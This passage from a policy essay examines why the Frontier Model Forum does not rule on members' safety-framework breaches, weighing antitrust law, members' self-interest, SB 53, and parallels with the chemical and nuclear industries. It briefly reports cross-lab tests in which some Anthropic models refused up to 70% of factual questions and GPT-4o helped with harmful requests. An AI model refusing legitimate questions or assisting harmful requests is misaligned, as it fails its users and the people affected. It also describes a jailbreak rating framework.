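The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued more broadly in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, developers' in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees" (quoted in Just Security). This was too pessimistic, because the Forum's members signed their agreement three months after the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines.

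The lawyers may still have made the agreement narrower than the engineers wanted. But the Institute was describing conversations between employees, which are quite different from a vote on whether a company broke its safety framework. Anthropic's request for clarity about safety standards is more relevant, since somebody might enforce a standard, but Anthropic did not ask for permission to judge competitors.

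Lawyers also disagree about how much the law forbids. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Developers might still hold back if their own lawyers read the law more strictly.

The Forum's publications page includes five comments to government bodies on other subjects, but none to the antitrust agencies' 2026 inquiry into new guidance. If the Forum wanted to judge its members and only antitrust law stopped it, it would have had good reason to raise the issue there. The missing comment suggests that the Forum has other reasons for issuing no rulings, but the evidence is weak because members may have preferred to comment separately or talk to officials in private.

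### Six directors and six possible defendants

The members' control of the Forum is a simpler explanation than antitrust. A director who votes to investigate Larkin may later face a vote on their own employer. Each company might be safer if all six followed their frameworks, but each has a reason to avoid creating a panel that could embarrass it. Companies would have that reason even if every director took safety seriously.

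Outsiders could have made it easier for the Frontier Model Forum to judge its members' conduct. The Forum's founders promised in 2023 to set up an advisory board within months, with people from a range of backgrounds. In a 2024 version of *Our mission*, the Forum still expected advice from a global board that would include academics and civil society. It no longer mentions such a board when it describes its governance.

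Antitrust law does not explain why the Forum dropped the idea of outside advisers. Since *Allied Tube*, a good lawyer would have wanted more people with no commercial interest in the result, especially if the Forum ever planned to judge anyone. The members may have had ordinary reasons for dropping the idea, such as confidentiality or the difficulty of choosing advisers. As far as outsiders can tell, only the members' representatives now oversee the Forum.

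Vague promises would also make rulings difficult. Felstead discusses a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the clause has no measurable criteria. A panel could argue for months about whether a competitor was safety-conscious, and OpenAI could reasonably reject almost any conclusion it reached.

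Safety frameworks are usually more specific than this, though Larkin's dispute over what counts as a "new model" could arise under many of them. The Forum has tried to make some of the terms easier to compare. In May 2025 it published a brief on an emerging consensus about when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum went further with *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework rates a jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily attackers can use it and how easily they can discover it. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

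The Forum's members have accepted its common scale for measuring one another's failures, although a severe rating for a jailbreak of Larkin's model would embarrass Larkin. But a model can have a serious weakness even if its developer kept every promise, and the Forum has not offered to rule on who was at fault.

The members also have legal reasons, unrelated to antitrust, to avoid a written finding that one of them broke its framework. Customers could quote the finding in a lawsuit, and the FTC could use it as evidence of deception. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A ruling against Larkin could give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case.

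SB 53 may also make the Forum's judgment seem less necessary, because a California official can now enforce a developer's promises. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum likewise treats formal incident reports as something companies send to government authorities for oversight. But SB 53 cannot explain why the Forum issued no rulings in its first two years, before the law took effect. A $1 million penalty is also small for companies of this size, so a private ruling might still add some pressure.

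The members could also report Larkin to the attorney general, and Noerr immunity would protect them. There is no public record of the Forum making such a referral, though it could have made one privately.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published criticism of each other by arrangement. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and in August both published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy but made few false statements.

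Antitrust risk did not prevent this, even though each company was judging its competitor's products with no neutral party involved. The risk was presumably low because the models were already on sale, neither company told customers to stop buying them, and neither promised to withdraw a model that did badly.

The two companies chose the tests, and each knew it would have its turn to criticise the other. They did not rule on whether either had broken a safety framework. A developer may accept an unflattering result more easily on those terms than when five competitors outvote it. The Forum could have organised the same exercise for all six members. Since two of them did this without new antitrust guidance, antitrust law does not seem to fully explain why the other four did not join in.

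### Chemical companies without sanctions

The American chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution. Every member had to take part, but for years members assessed their own progress.

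In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the pollution records of members and non-members from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s and found that members were, if anything, improving more slowly. They concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

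Antitrust law may have made the chemical industry's association reluctant to expel members, since they competed with one another. But many chemical companies did business without belonging to it, so under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* an expelled company would have had trouble showing that it needed membership to compete. A court would probably have applied the rule of reason. The association might still have lost, but it would have had a respectable defence.

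In the 2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Section 1 had not changed, so antitrust law was presumably not the reason the association hadn't required this earlier. Legal caution could still have influenced the choice of sanction, because an outside auditor's certification carries much less antitrust risk than an expulsion that competitors vote for. After *Hydrolevel*, ASME similarly changed who answered inquiries but kept answering them.

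### Nuclear operators who graded one another

The companies that ran American nuclear power plants went much further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visited plants and graded them. INPO kept the reports confidential, but its president discussed the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so executives whose plants were badly run had to face peers who knew it.

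INPO could also press a company's board to act. In 1987 federal regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO had been unhappy with the plant for years and now sharply criticised the management of its owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president and chairman left the following year.

Section 1 applied to these companies too, but they had less to fear from it. Most American electricity companies at the time had regional monopolies, with prices set by the state. If Peach Bottom closed, a company in Ohio would not gain Philadelphia Electric's customers, so Philadelphia Electric could not easily claim that its competitors had arranged a bad grade to take its business.

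The lack of competition also made the companies more willing to be judged, since they had few commercial secrets to protect from one another. A serious accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them, and federal regulators could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice. INPO therefore shows that rigorous peer judgment is possible under American law. It can't show whether AI developers avoid such judgment because of antitrust law or because they are rivals, since the nuclear operators faced little of either the antitrust risk or the rivalry that the Forum's members face.

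The Forum itself cites nuclear energy as an industry with useful lessons about handling safety information. The Forum would need far more money and staff to copy INPO's inspections, since a $3 million budget would not pay for many experts able to examine six of the world's most advanced AI developers. Its members could easily afford to give it more if they wanted inspections.

### Evidence that could settle the question

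The Forum's internal records would be the best evidence of whether antitrust law explains the lack of rulings. If they showed that the board seriously considered a conduct panel and dropped it after antitrust lawyers objected, the legal explanation would be much stronger. If they showed that nobody ever proposed one, or that directors objected mainly to publicity or losing control, antitrust law would look like a minor reason. The lawsuit by four AI subscribers might uncover some of the companies' messages, but Huamani describes a case about an alleged slowdown, so the plaintiffs may have no reason to ask about rulings.

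A change in the law would also help show whether antitrust is the reason, but only if it protected rulings. The bill now before Congress might not, so if it passed and the Forum still issued no rulings, that would prove little. A letter from the Justice Department approving an independent conduct panel would be a better test. If the members had such a letter and still did not create the panel, it would be hard to blame antitrust law.

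The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may provide an answer sooner. According to Stan, the three companies first wanted federal oversight and then turned to this plan. If the new body investigates and punishes members under current law, antitrust cannot have been what kept three of the Forum's founders from doing the same there. If its founders let it write standards but not enforce them, their reasons for leaving out enforcement will be better evidence than the omission itself.
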